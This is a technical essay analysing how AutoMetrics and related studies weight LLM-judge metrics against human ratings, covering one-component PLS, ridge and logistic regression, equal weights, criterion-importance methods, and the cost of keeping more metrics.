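In the original data, the three metrics have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 with the human ratings. Dividing each PLS weight by the metric's correlation gives 0.77 every time. This isn't a coincidence. Ryan and colleagues don't discuss it, but it follows from their formula. The entry of Xᵀy for metric j is the sum of its standardised scores times the labels, which equals N·d·rⱼ, where d is the standard deviation of the labels and rⱼ is the metric's Pearson correlation with them. N and d are the same for every metric, so they cancel when w is scaled to length 1:

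wⱼ = rⱼ / √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ²).

In one-component PLS, each metric's weight depends only on its own correlation with the labels, apart from a scale factor shared by all the weights. The method is stable because it ignores the correlations between metrics in XᵀX that make least squares unstable.

PLS therefore also counts shared information more than once. If a third culture metric gave the same scores as the culture criterion, it would receive the same weight, and local culture would have more influence on the final score even though the third metric added no new information about the plans.

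This result is exact only for a single component. PLS can add more components, each a combination that explains what the earlier ones missed. Each extra component accounts for more of the overlap, and with all of them PLS gives the same answer as least squares, provided the least-squares solution is unique. The formula Ryan and colleagues publish has one component, but the documentation for their released package lists PLS as the default regression without giving a number of components.

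*Ridge regression* offers a compromise. It adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the squared error, which changes the solution to

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, this is least squares. As λ becomes very large, XᵀX matters less and less, and b points in the same direction as Xᵀy, so the relative weights approach those of one-component PLS. Values in between take some account of overlap without letting the weights swing so far. But somebody has to choose λ, usually by testing several values on held-out labels, and 37 labels don't leave many to hold out. One-component PLS has nothing to tune.

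The package also offers ridge regression and *lasso*, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to exactly zero. Lasso often keeps one metric from a group of similar ones, so it could be a better way to choose a varied set. Ryan and colleagues vary the number of metrics they keep in their published regression experiments, but they always use PLS. PLS is a reasonable choice for so few labels, but they don't show that it beats ridge or lasso.

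### Selecting the metrics and fitting again

AutoMetrics first fits PLS on all k candidate metrics, ranks them by the absolute value of their weights, and keeps the top n (five by default). It then fits PLS again on those n metrics alone.

With one component, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels, so AutoMetrics could skip the first regression, correlate each metric with the labels separately, and select the same five. The second regression keeps the relative weights of the remaining metrics and changes only the scale of w and the value of β. In the example, keeping two metrics would give the culture criterion and the culture rubric weights of 0.75 and 0.66, the same 9 to 8 ratio as before.

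In the example, the ranking also drops the timetable metric and keeps two metrics about local culture, because it does not penalize near-duplicates. In the published run on travel plans, two of the five selected metrics were about cultural and local experiences.

The last step removes generated metrics with negative weights. This rule would be much riskier with least squares, where a useful metric can get a negative weight simply because it overlaps with another, as the culture criterion did after the swap. With one-component PLS, a negative weight always means that the metric's own scores go down as the labels go up.

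Because AutoMetrics removes metrics with negative weights after it selects the top n, it can end up with fewer than n. This happened when Ryan and colleagues built an evaluator for an airline customer-service agent, using a set of simulated tasks called τ-bench (unrelated to Kendall's τ). They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks and labeled each run as a success or failure. AutoMetrics selected five metrics, but two had negative weights, so the final evaluator had three. Ryan and colleagues warn that with runs from only 25 tasks, metrics can begin to reflect peculiarities of the data. If AutoMetrics had removed the negative metrics before ranking, it could have filled the two empty places with the next-best candidates.

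Ryan and colleagues exempt existing metrics because some of them, such as length, can properly go down as quality goes up. But the exemption covers the whole bank, including metrics that are supposed to measure quality. In the published run on simplified sentences, the paraphrase metric ParaScoreFree has a coefficient of −1.61, almost as large as the four positive ones, which range from 1.63 to 1.71. (No entry of w can exceed 1, so the published coefficients must include β.)

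ParaScoreFree gives high scores to paraphrases that keep the meaning of the original but change the wording. The negative sign could reflect a real effect, since a good simplification often drops details, which makes it less similar to the original. The sign could also be an accident of the training data.

### Logistic regression for pairwise labels

When the labels are choices between two responses, the usual model is a *logistic regression* on score differences. Let d be the vector of response A's scores minus response B's, with one entry per criterion. The model is

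P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bᵀd)).

Suppose factual accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.1. Response A scores 8 on accuracy and 3 on brevity, and response B scores 6 and 7. Then bᵀd = 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. Taking differences also removes anything that affects both responses' scores equally, such as the difficulty of the prompt.

The fit chooses b to minimise

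−Σ log P(the choice that people made) + λ‖b‖².

The second term is an *L2 penalty*, as in ridge regression. With many criteria and few pairs, some weighted combination of scores may predict every training choice correctly. Increasing those weights proportionally would then always improve the fit, so without the penalty they would grow without limit.

The penalty also affects duplicate criteria differently than one-component PLS does. Splitting a weight of 0.4 into two weights of 0.2 on identical criteria leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the penalty, from 0.16λ to 0.08λ. With a light penalty, two copies of a criterion therefore have about as much influence together as one would have alone. Under a very heavy penalty, each weight becomes proportional to the average margin by which the preferred response wins on that criterion, regardless of the other criteria, so this advantage disappears.

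Roy and colleagues used this model in their regression test of the PReMISE criteria, using DeepSeek-V3's scores from 0 to 10 on 1,000 pairs from each dataset. They divided the pairs into five parts, fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. In each round, they chose the penalty strength by cross-validation within the four training parts, so the test pairs did not influence it.

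With PReMISE's first list of criteria, accuracy was 58.1% on HH-RLHF, 60.8% on an expert subset of Chatbot Arena, 66.5% on HelpSteer3 and 80.4% on UltraFeedback. Guessing would give 50%. The regression setup was the same each time, so the differences must come from the preferences and how well the criteria capture them. These tests had about 50 pairs per criterion, far more labels per weight than AutoMetrics has on its small datasets.

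*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates machine-written literature surveys in ten academic disciplines, and fits separate weights for each discipline's outlines, contents and reference lists. Its model is also a logistic regression on score differences with an L2 penalty, but it requires every weight to be zero or more. This constraint lets the fit adjust the other weights while it holds an unwanted one at zero, whereas deleting a negative metric after a fit leaves the other weights unchanged, even though they may have depended on it. The constraint is therefore better than deletion for a regression that accounts for overlap between metrics, but one-component PLS would gain little from it because its relative weights don't depend on one another.

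Guo and colleagues took the preferences for this fit from Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the resulting scores against the judgments of 30 experts. Their weights are therefore estimates of one language model's preferences, although the method would work the same way with human choices.

### Squared error, Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ

Ryan and colleagues report Kendall's τ, but PLS doesn't maximise it. The closest theoretical result is about Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the conditional mean, the average label people would give to outputs with the same features, both minimises squared error and maximises Pearson correlation. Multiplying this prediction by a positive factor or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation.

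They needed this result to train LLM judges because squared error can serve as a reward for a single prediction, while correlation can only be computed over a set of predictions. But the theorem is about the best possible predictor for a whole population, and doesn't guarantee that a regression on 37 labels will come close to it.

Similarly, on a small sample, least squares finds the weighted sum of the metrics with the highest Pearson correlation on the training labels. PLS maximises covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the combined score and the labels. It therefore accepts a lower correlation if that makes the combined score vary more, which happens when the metrics agree with one another. In the worked example, PLS reaches a correlation of 0.929, slightly below the maximum of 0.935.

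A higher Pearson correlation doesn't always mean a higher τ. In the example, PLS has a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the culture criterion alone, but both rank the plans in the same order, with B above A, so both have a τ of 0.8.

The two goals can conflict. For example, suppose 40% of travellers rate bold travel plans 5 and 60% rate them 1, while everyone rates bland plans 2. The bold plans have the higher average, 2.6, so the predictions with the least squared error rank them first. But a randomly chosen bland plan has a higher rating than a randomly chosen bold one 60% of the time, so a metric that ranked the bland plans first would have a higher τ.

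In practice, training to minimize squared error usually improves the ranking too. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with their method, its Pearson correlation with the correct scores was 0.084 higher than that of a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. Its Spearman correlation, which like τ depends only on order, was 0.072 higher.

A regression could aim at τ more directly by learning from pairs of outputs, with the higher-rated output in each pair as the preferred one. A logistic regression on the score differences would then penalise pairs in the wrong order. Maximising τ itself is awkward because it stays constant as the weights change and then jumps when two outputs swap places. The five travel plans would provide ten pairs, but these would add no information about what people like beyond the five independent ratings.

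## What the learned weights are worth and what they mean

A developer could standardise the scores and average them instead of fitting weights. Psychologists found decades ago that equal weights often predict new cases about as well as a regression does.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a linear model *proper* if its weights come from a method such as regression that optimises the predictions, and *improper* if they come from intuition or are all equal. Earlier research had shown that proper models beat experts' intuition at predicting outcomes such as graduate students' grades. Dawes presented evidence that improper models do too, and called equal weights "quite robust".

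*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of the examples, a rule that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In one small sample, the result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones. The rule's two weights differ only in sign.

In a passage that Cook quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a method of choosing scores that have some validity for predicting the outcome, putting them on a comparable scale, and weighting them equally. On new cases, the result is likely to be as accurate as a regression that was optimal for the original sample. The regression's weights partly reflect accidents of that sample, which can't affect equal weights.

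Generated criteria fit only part of this recipe. Their wording shows their direction, but nobody knows in advance which ones have any validity. The developer therefore needs labels to choose criteria, even if equal weights are good enough afterwards.

### Fitted weights against a plain average

*HD-Eval*, from February 2024, includes a direct test with an LLM judge. GPT-4 scored each output on a hierarchy of criteria up to three levels deep, and a small neural network combined the scores to predict human ratings. The researchers then replaced the network with a plain average. They also tried other ways of combining the scores, including an ordinary linear regression. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings when half the data was available for training:

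| Task | GPT-4 without the hierarchy | Plain average | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| Replies in a conversation | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.616 |
| Sentences about hotels | 0.436 | 0.406 | 0.512 | 0.510 |

The network beat the average on all three tasks, by 0.062, 0.016 and 0.104. But a network can also learn nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria, so linear regression is a better test of weighting alone. Its gains over the average were 0.028, −0.001 and 0.106. On the news summaries, fitting also barely improved the Spearman rank correlation, which was 0.530 for the average, 0.534 for linear regression and 0.535 for the network.

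Linear weights help a lot only on the sentences about hotels. That is also the only task where the plain average did worse than GPT-4 without the hierarchy, which suggests that some of the criteria had little to do with the ratings. *HD-Eval* uses the labels to decide which criteria to split further, but it keeps them all in the final combination. The only way to discard a bad criterion is to give it a weight near zero, so the test measures selection and weighting together.

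A small calculation shows how much selection alone can do. Suppose five metrics each have a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings and 0.5 with one another. The correlation of their average with the ratings is

(5 × 0.4) / √(5 + 20 × 0.5) = 0.52,

where the 20 counts each of the ten pairs of metrics twice. Adding ten metrics of pure noise leaves the numerator unchanged and raises the number under the root from 15 to 25, so the correlation falls to 0.40. A regression that gave the noise zero weight would recover 0.52. It would look like a success for fitted weights, even though the five useful metrics all had the same weight.

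Fitted weights can also make the metric worse when labels are scarce. With a quarter of the data for training, linear regression's correlation on the conversation task fell from 0.599 to 0.495, well below the plain average's 0.600. The criteria in a hierarchy overlap by design, which makes least squares unstable.

Some more flexible methods avoided this failure. With a quarter of the data, the neural network still reached 0.591, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.589. A single decision tree reached only 0.401, and even with half the data it did worse than the plain average on all three tasks.

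### How much of the gain is rescaling

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, report a larger experiment, although no people took part in it. Ten LLM judges scored 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback, each on one quality such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. To simulate human raters, a language model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each response received a rating from one persona, chosen at random. The researchers trained on 80% of the responses and measured R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, on the rest:

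| Combination | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear baseline | 0.544 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each judge) | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues describe the gain over the mean as an improvement of about 15%. The linear baseline is the key to interpreting it. Its name suggests a regression with ten weights, but they describe it as a regression on the mean of the judges or on the best judge alone. The figure of 0.544 presumably belongs to the mean, in which case the model is

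predicted rating = a + b × (mean of the ten judges).

Rescaling the mean corrects the average level and spread of the predictions while giving every judge the same weight. It accounts for 0.046 of the neural network's total gain of 0.080, or more than half. Rescaling can't change which of two responses scores higher, so it would add nothing to Kendall's τ. The remaining 0.034 comes from unequal weights, curves and interactions. The paper's main comparison doesn't include a linear model with ten separate weights, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The correlation rises from about 0.74 with the rescaled mean to about 0.76 with the neural network.

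Improving the labels helped more than improving the formula. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced the rating from a single random persona with the average rating of all 14, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695.

One clear advantage of learned combinations is that they can correct a badly calibrated judge. In one test, Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores to make them too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to use the ends of the scale. The R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned models stayed fairly stable. This matters more for a developer who needs accurate absolute scores than for one who only needs a ranking, since the distortions kept each judge's scores in the same order.

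Learned combinations can also fit faults in the labels. When half the training personas squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8, R² dropped below 0.40. The plain mean, which doesn't train on labels, scored 0.498.

### Weights that a language model assigns

A developer with no labels could ask a language model how much each criterion matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In its setup, each prompt has its own list of criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and a response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

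With equal weights, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the criteria are a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. A response with a heading, the wrong city and a friendly closing scores 2/3, while "Paris" alone scores 1/3.

Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, gets the weights from comparisons between two criteria at a time:

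1. For every pair of criteria, a model judges which one matters more for the prompt. It sees each pair in both orders, and the judgment counts only if both answers agree.
2. The method records the results in a matrix A. The entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed number α, greater than 1, if criterion i matters more than criterion j. It is 1/α if criterion i matters less, and 1 otherwise.
3. The weights are the principal eigenvector of A. This is the vector w of positive weights, adding up to 1, for which Aw = λw, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.
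4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model makes them again with its earlier judgments in view. The method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

In the example, a correct answer matters more than either of the other criteria, which matter equally. With α = 3, the matrix and weights satisfy

| | Correct answer | Heading | Friendly closing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
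| Correct answer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first row gives 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is 3 times its weight of 0.6, and the other rows also give 3 times their weights. "Paris" now scores 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4. With α = 2, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two responses would tie.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks in which one of two responses is known to be better. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the responses. The table shows how often each set of weights favoured the better response. In the "direct" column, GPT-4.1 assigned numerical weights to all the criteria at once. RRD-WU gives less weight to criteria whose results are correlated, regardless of their importance.

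| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | RRD-WU | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

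Directly assigned weights beat equal weights by only 0.2 percentage points on average and did worse on two benchmarks. Weights derived from pairwise comparisons gained 2.6 points on average. The largest gain was 4.2 points, or 5.79% in relative terms, which is the figure Yang and colleagues report.

RRD-WU gained 1.7 points on average, nearly two-thirds as much, by correcting only for overlap. Much of the harm from equal weights in these tests may therefore come from counting the same quality several times. AutoMetrics may have the same problem, because one-component PLS also counts overlapping metrics more than once.

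There are two reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. First, Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which could somewhat inflate the results, although they report that every value they tried from 2 up beat RRD-WU on average across four benchmarks. Second, the scoring rule gives half credit for ties. With equal weights, two responses tie whenever they meet the same number of criteria, so almost any unequal weights that are slightly better than random will raise accuracy by breaking ties. Ties are much rarer when an evaluator averages several scores from 1 to 5.

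Yang and colleagues don't compare their weights with weights fitted to human labels. Their results support model-assigned weights for a developer who has no labels and whose list mixes essential criteria with trivial ones. AutoMetrics, by contrast, uses labels to remove most of the candidates before it sets its final weights.

### The weights that AutoMetrics produces

Ryan and colleagues publish one example of a final evaluator for each of their five main datasets. Each evaluator has five metrics, and their weights turn out to be quite similar in size:

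| Dataset | Smallest and largest weight, ignoring sign | Largest divided by smallest | Correlation with an equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 1.61 to 1.71 | 1.06 | above 0.999 |
| CoGym | 0.162 to 0.196 | 1.21 | 0.997 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.163 to 0.205 | 1.26 | 0.996 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.022 to 0.033 | 1.49 | 0.990 |
| EvalGen | 0.065 to 0.114 | 1.75 | 0.977 |

The weights are comparable only within a row because the labels have different scales. SimpEval's weights are large because its ratings run from 1 to 100.

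The last column, calculated from the published weights, shows how closely an evaluator with five equal weights (and the same signs) would follow the published one if the five metrics were uncorrelated. Positive correlations between metrics would usually bring the two evaluators closer. For example, EvalGen's value would rise from 0.977 to 0.996 if every pair of its metrics had a correlation of 0.5.

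The weights are similar because AutoMetrics keeps only the few metrics that correlate most strongly with the labels, and the highest few correlations in a long list are often close together.

The remaining differences may be mostly noise. In the CoGym example, if the highest of the five metrics' correlations with the ratings was 0.45, the lowest was 0.37. A correlation of about 0.4, estimated from 37 travel plans, has a standard error of about 0.14. The difference between two metrics' correlations is less uncertain if the metrics correlate with each other, but even if they do so at 0.8, its standard error is about 0.09, so a gap of 0.08 is too small to establish which metric matters more.

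Knowing the correct order would hardly help. Suppose CoGym's five metrics correlate at 0.5 with one another, and their true correlations with the ratings average 0.4 and are exactly proportional to the published weights. The combined score would then correlate with the ratings at 0.516 using equal weights and at 0.519 using the published weights.

AutoMetrics therefore gets most of its value from selecting metrics, and little from weighting them. It also needs the labels to set the sign of an existing metric such as ParaScoreFree, which lowers the score for simplified sentences. Replacing the final weights with 1 and −1 would probably make little difference. Ryan and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would take little work to run on their existing scores.

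### The argument from weights to values

Ryan and colleagues also claim, based on the weights, that AutoMetrics "reveals actionable insights into what users value". Their paper's opening figure converts regression coefficients into percentages of relative importance. In the published EvalGen example, following the required format would get 26% and avoiding mention of weaknesses 15%. *HD-Eval* likewise treats the importance of its criteria as a way to understand human preferences.

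The inference from a weight to a value relies on three premises:

- The score measures the quality in the metric's name.
- The weight reflects how much that quality affected the ratings.
- The people who gave the ratings represent the system's users.

A metric can predict ratings well even if all three premises are false. But the premises matter when a developer uses the weights to decide what to improve or to tell colleagues what customers want.

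### Whether a score measures what its name says

The "Readability Score" that AutoMetrics selected for simplified sentences is supposed to use measures such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The formula gives a 20-word sentence with 30 syllables a grade of 9.9. Splitting it into two 10-word sentences lowers the grade to 6.0, even if the split makes the passage harder to follow. But the metric is only a prompt for Qwen3-32B, and nothing in the procedure makes the model count syllables or apply the formula. Its score could reflect familiar words, a clear main point or just a good overall impression.

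The scores could plausibly reflect a general impression. Three of the other metrics in the set cover suitability for a general audience, conciseness, and clarity and readability, and all four metrics have similar weights. People may care almost equally about four separate qualities, but the weights would look the same if all four scores reflected a single overall impression of how simple each sentence was.

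A developer could check whether a metric measures what it should by computing the actual grade level of each output and comparing it with the judge's scores, or by asking people to rate the same quality. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to quantify. They publish the metric descriptions and make the judge's reasoning available. Reading these can reveal an obvious mismatch, but a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the reasons given.

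Many of the selected metrics don't measure a specific quality. In the HelpSteer2 example, four of the five are reward models or judges that AutoMetrics optimised to predict helpfulness ratings, and they have 82% of the total weight. Such a metric can predict helpfulness without showing what makes a response helpful. The fifth metric, accuracy, is the only specific criterion and has the other 18%. For code suggestions, the two reward models and the optimised judge have 63% of the weight.

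### Whether a weight isolates one quality

An idea's share of the total weight depends partly on how many versions of it the model happens to generate. In the CoGym example, the two largest weights belong to a rubric called "Cultural and Local Integration" and a single criterion called "Cultural and Local Experiences". Together they have 43% of the total weight, which could lead a developer to conclude that local culture is by far the most important part of a travel plan. If the model had proposed only one of them, and the other three metrics had stayed the same, culture's share would be about 28%, even though the travellers' preferences would be identical.

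Even a metric with no near-duplicate can get its weight from a quality it doesn't describe. In one CoGym example, a traveller wanted a plan for a trip to Yangzhou, China. The agent's final output was only a question about how many days the traveller would stay, and the traveller rated it 2 out of 5. A judge would presumably score it low on local culture, choice of hotels and a realistic timetable. An example like this strengthens the correlation of all three metrics with the ratings, even though the obvious problem is that the output contained no plan.

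A regression that accounts for overlap would address some of this, but its weights are hard to interpret for a different reason. When two criteria share information, the regression may give most of the weight to one of them. In the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, truthfulness was among the most important judges and honesty among the least. The honesty judge checks whether a response expresses uncertainty appropriately, but the truthfulness judge's rubric also rewards responses that acknowledge uncertainty. Honesty may rank low only because the truthfulness judge already covers it.

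Another problem is that the importance measure is 1 minus a p-value. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if a judge had no effect, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 1,600 training responses, even a small effect can produce a tiny p-value. Two judges with p-values of 0.04 and 0.0001 would get importances of 0.96 and 0.9999, although one effect might be much larger than the other.

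*HD-Eval* uses *permutation importance*, which measures the size of an effect. It shuffles one criterion's scores among the outputs and records how much worse the predictions become. But if two criteria carry the same information, both can appear unimportant, because shuffling one leaves the other intact.

A weight also depends on how much the outputs differ. Suppose that one response in 200 is offensive, which lowers its rating by 2 points, and that half the responses have a heading, which raises their rating by 0.5. A standardised weight is the effect on the rating multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature:

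| Feature | Share of responses | Effect on rating | Standard deviation | Size of standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | 0.5% | −2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Heading | 50% | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The heading gets the larger weight, although raters care four times as much about offensive content when it occurs. This could explain why harmlessness contributed so little to the predictions in the study by Sprejer and colleagues, who call the result concerning for safety-critical applications. If few of the 2,000 responses were harmful, the judge's harmlessness scores would barely vary, even if the personas strongly objected to harm.

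To separate these explanations, a researcher could add or remove local food and customs in existing travel plans, leave everything else alone, and ask travellers to rate both versions. The difference in ratings would estimate the effect of local culture itself, which a regression on unedited plans can't estimate reliably.

### Whether the raters represent the users

The largest weight in the CoGym example belongs to the rubric that repeatedly mentions eating KFC at Christmas. Its top level also mentions winter illuminations in Sapporo. For a trip anywhere else, the judge has to guess a fair equivalent. The weight may reflect a few winter trips to Japan as much as what travellers in general want.

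With only 37 training plans, an unusual trip can strongly affect both the wording of the criteria and their weights. Ryan and colleagues advise users to collect data that represents the opinions and population they want the evaluation to cover. They also recommend that domain experts look for metrics with accidental correlations, since the automatic filter misses some. An expert would probably notice the KFC rubric, but would find it harder to notice a preference that is missing because nobody in the sample had it.

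The raters may not be users. Two researchers graded the product descriptions in EvalGen, and the evaluator learned to reward descriptions that omit a product's weaknesses. That is reasonable for sales copy, which the prompt asked for, but a shopper with sensitive skin might be glad to read that a cream "may clog pores". The criterion's weight reflects the standards of two people judging copy on a seller's behalf, so it would be a mistake to tell the seller that customers value such omissions.

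Different groups of raters can give almost unrelated scores. *HD-Eval* compares ratings of news summaries by experts and by crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the average Pearson correlation between the two groups ranged from −0.005 to 0.065. Whether the crowd workers were careless or had different standards, weights fitted to the experts' ratings would not describe what the crowd workers rewarded.

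Pooling ratings from different groups can also hide what each group wants. Suppose half the travellers like detailed schedules and the other half dislike them just as strongly. The amount of detail would have about zero correlation with the pooled ratings, so AutoMetrics would probably drop it, even though every traveller cares about it.

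## How many metrics to keep, and what each one costs to run

AutoMetrics keeps five metrics by default. Keeping more could cover more of what the raters care about, but the evaluator must then run each extra metric on every new output.

### Setup cost and running cost

*Setup cost* is what a developer spends once to build the evaluator. It covers generating the metrics, optimising the judge prompts, and scoring the N labelled outputs on all k metrics in the candidate pool. *Running cost* is what the developer spends each time the finished evaluator scores a new output. If every metric takes one call to a model, the scoring takes

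kN + nM

calls in total, where n is the number of metrics kept and M is the number of new outputs.

With 30 candidates and 80 labels, setup takes 2,400 calls. Scoring 10,000 new outputs then adds the following:

| Metrics kept | Setup calls | Running calls | Setup as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 10,000 | 19% |
| 5 | 2,400 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 2,400 | 200,000 | 1% |

Removing one metric from the selected set would save 10,000 calls, compared with a one-time saving of 800 from removing ten candidates from the pool. With five metrics, scoring more than 480 outputs takes more calls than the setup.

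The formula is a simplification. The example-based judge needs extra setup calls because AutoMetrics tries five sets of examples on the training data, which could add 400 calls with 80 labels. But at least 13 of the 30 candidates are existing metrics, and many of those don't use a language model.

Setup accounts for a larger share of the calls when there are fewer outputs to score. For the airline customer-service agent, Ryan and colleagues generated 30 metrics and had 200 labelled runs, so scoring every run on every metric took 6,000 calls. They kept three metrics and used them to guide improvements to the agent over 2,000 further runs. This took another 6,000 calls, so setup made up about half of the total.

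### Results for different numbers of metrics

Ryan and colleagues compared five values of n, each time starting from a pool of 30 candidates. The figures are Kendall's τ on the development data, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs with Qwen3-32B. The last row, which they don't report, is a simple average of the five datasets.

| Dataset | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
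| SimpEval | 0.232 ± 0.08 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.275 ± 0.02 | 0.309 ± 0.01 | 0.268 ± 0.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.393 ± 0.00 | 0.389 ± 0.02 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | 0.358 ± 0.01 | 0.350 ± 0.01 |
| EvalGen | 0.353 ± 0.23 | 0.503 ± 0.10 | 0.474 ± 0.03 | 0.461 ± 0.05 | 0.498 ± 0.04 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.147 ± 0.01 | 0.153 ± 0.01 |
| CoGym | 0.356 ± 0.00 | 0.302 ± 0.04 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.297 ± 0.05 | 0.361 ± 0.02 |
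| Average | 0.296 | 0.320 | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.326 |

On average, the first three metrics provide most of the gain. Going from three to twenty adds only 0.006, equivalent to putting about three more pairs in a thousand in the right order.

However, the early gain comes entirely from the product descriptions in EvalGen, where τ rises from 0.353 to 0.503. Without that dataset, the average stays between 0.27 and 0.29 for every n. The best n also varies by dataset: 10 for simplified sentences, 1 for chatbot responses, 3 for product descriptions, and 20 for code suggestions and travel plans.

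The intervals are a better reason to keep several metrics. With one metric on EvalGen, the interval is ±0.23, which implies that τ varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A developer who ran AutoMetrics once could easily have gotten an evaluator with a τ of 0.15 or 0.55. With five metrics, the interval shrinks to ±0.03, because one unlucky choice matters less among five.

Keeping a single metric gives an interval of ±0.00 on three datasets. AutoMetrics generates new metrics in every run, so identical results suggest that it selected the same existing metric each time. For the chatbot responses in HelpSteer2, this was probably a reward model. That metric scored 0.393 alone, and adding the nineteen next-best metrics lowered the score.

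Ryan and colleagues chose five metrics as the default for two reasons. Five came second on two of the five tasks, and it was the cheapest setting that kept the variation between runs low. The ranking is weak support because three metrics did at least as well, coming first on EvalGen, second on HelpSteer2, and tied with five for second on RealHumanEval. The claim about variation has better support. The average half-width of the intervals is 0.016 with five metrics, 0.038 with three, and 0.022 with twenty. However, most of the difference between three and five comes from EvalGen, and five runs give only a rough estimate of variation.

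All five runs on a dataset also share the same development outputs, so the intervals don't show how much τ would change with different outputs. That uncertainty is large for EvalGen and CoGym, which have few outputs to test on.

Five metrics is therefore a sensible default but not a well-established optimum. Using three instead would cut the running calls by 40% and lower the average τ by 0.003. If a good reward model already exists for the task, one metric may be enough.

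### Results for different pool sizes

Here the selected set stays at five, and the size of the pool changes:

| Dataset | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.257 ± 0.03 | 0.245 ± 0.02 | 0.286 ± 0.02 | 0.275 ± 0.02 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.336 ± 0.03 | 0.352 ± 0.01 | 0.378 ± 0.01 | 0.387 ± 0.00 |
| EvalGen | 0.414 ± 0.12 | 0.469 ± 0.06 | 0.522 ± 0.02 | 0.474 ± 0.03 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.124 ± 0.02 | 0.128 ± 0.01 | 0.141 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 |
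| CoGym | 0.385 ± 0.04 | 0.371 ± 0.02 | 0.302 ± 0.06 | 0.329 ± 0.02 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.313 | 0.326 | 0.323 |

τ grows roughly linearly with the number of candidates on HelpSteer2 and RealHumanEval, which have thousands of labels. On SimpEval and EvalGen, it peaks at 20 candidates, although Ryan and colleagues describe CoGym as the only exception to the roughly linear growth.

With a pool of five, the regression has no selection to make, because a language model has already picked the five metrics by reading their descriptions. The labels only set the weights and remove generated metrics whose weights are negative. Comparing a pool of 5 with a pool of 30 therefore shows how much selecting with labels helps. τ rises by 0.051 on HelpSteer2, 0.060 on EvalGen and 0.028 on RealHumanEval, but falls by 0.056 on CoGym. Ryan and colleagues attribute the fall to existing metrics that match a small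 set of ratings by chance. The top five from the search are often generated metrics, so a small pool contains fewer of these chance matches.

The pool's contents matter at least as much as its size. A pool with only generated metrics averaged 0.330, slightly above the full pool of 30, although the default settings generate only 17 metrics. It did much better on CoGym (0.433 against 0.329) and much worse on HelpSteer2 (0.308 against 0.387), where it lacked the reward models. The quality of the search also matters. Giving the language model a one-sentence description of each metric instead of its full metric card lowered the average for a pool of 20 from 0.326 to 0.292.

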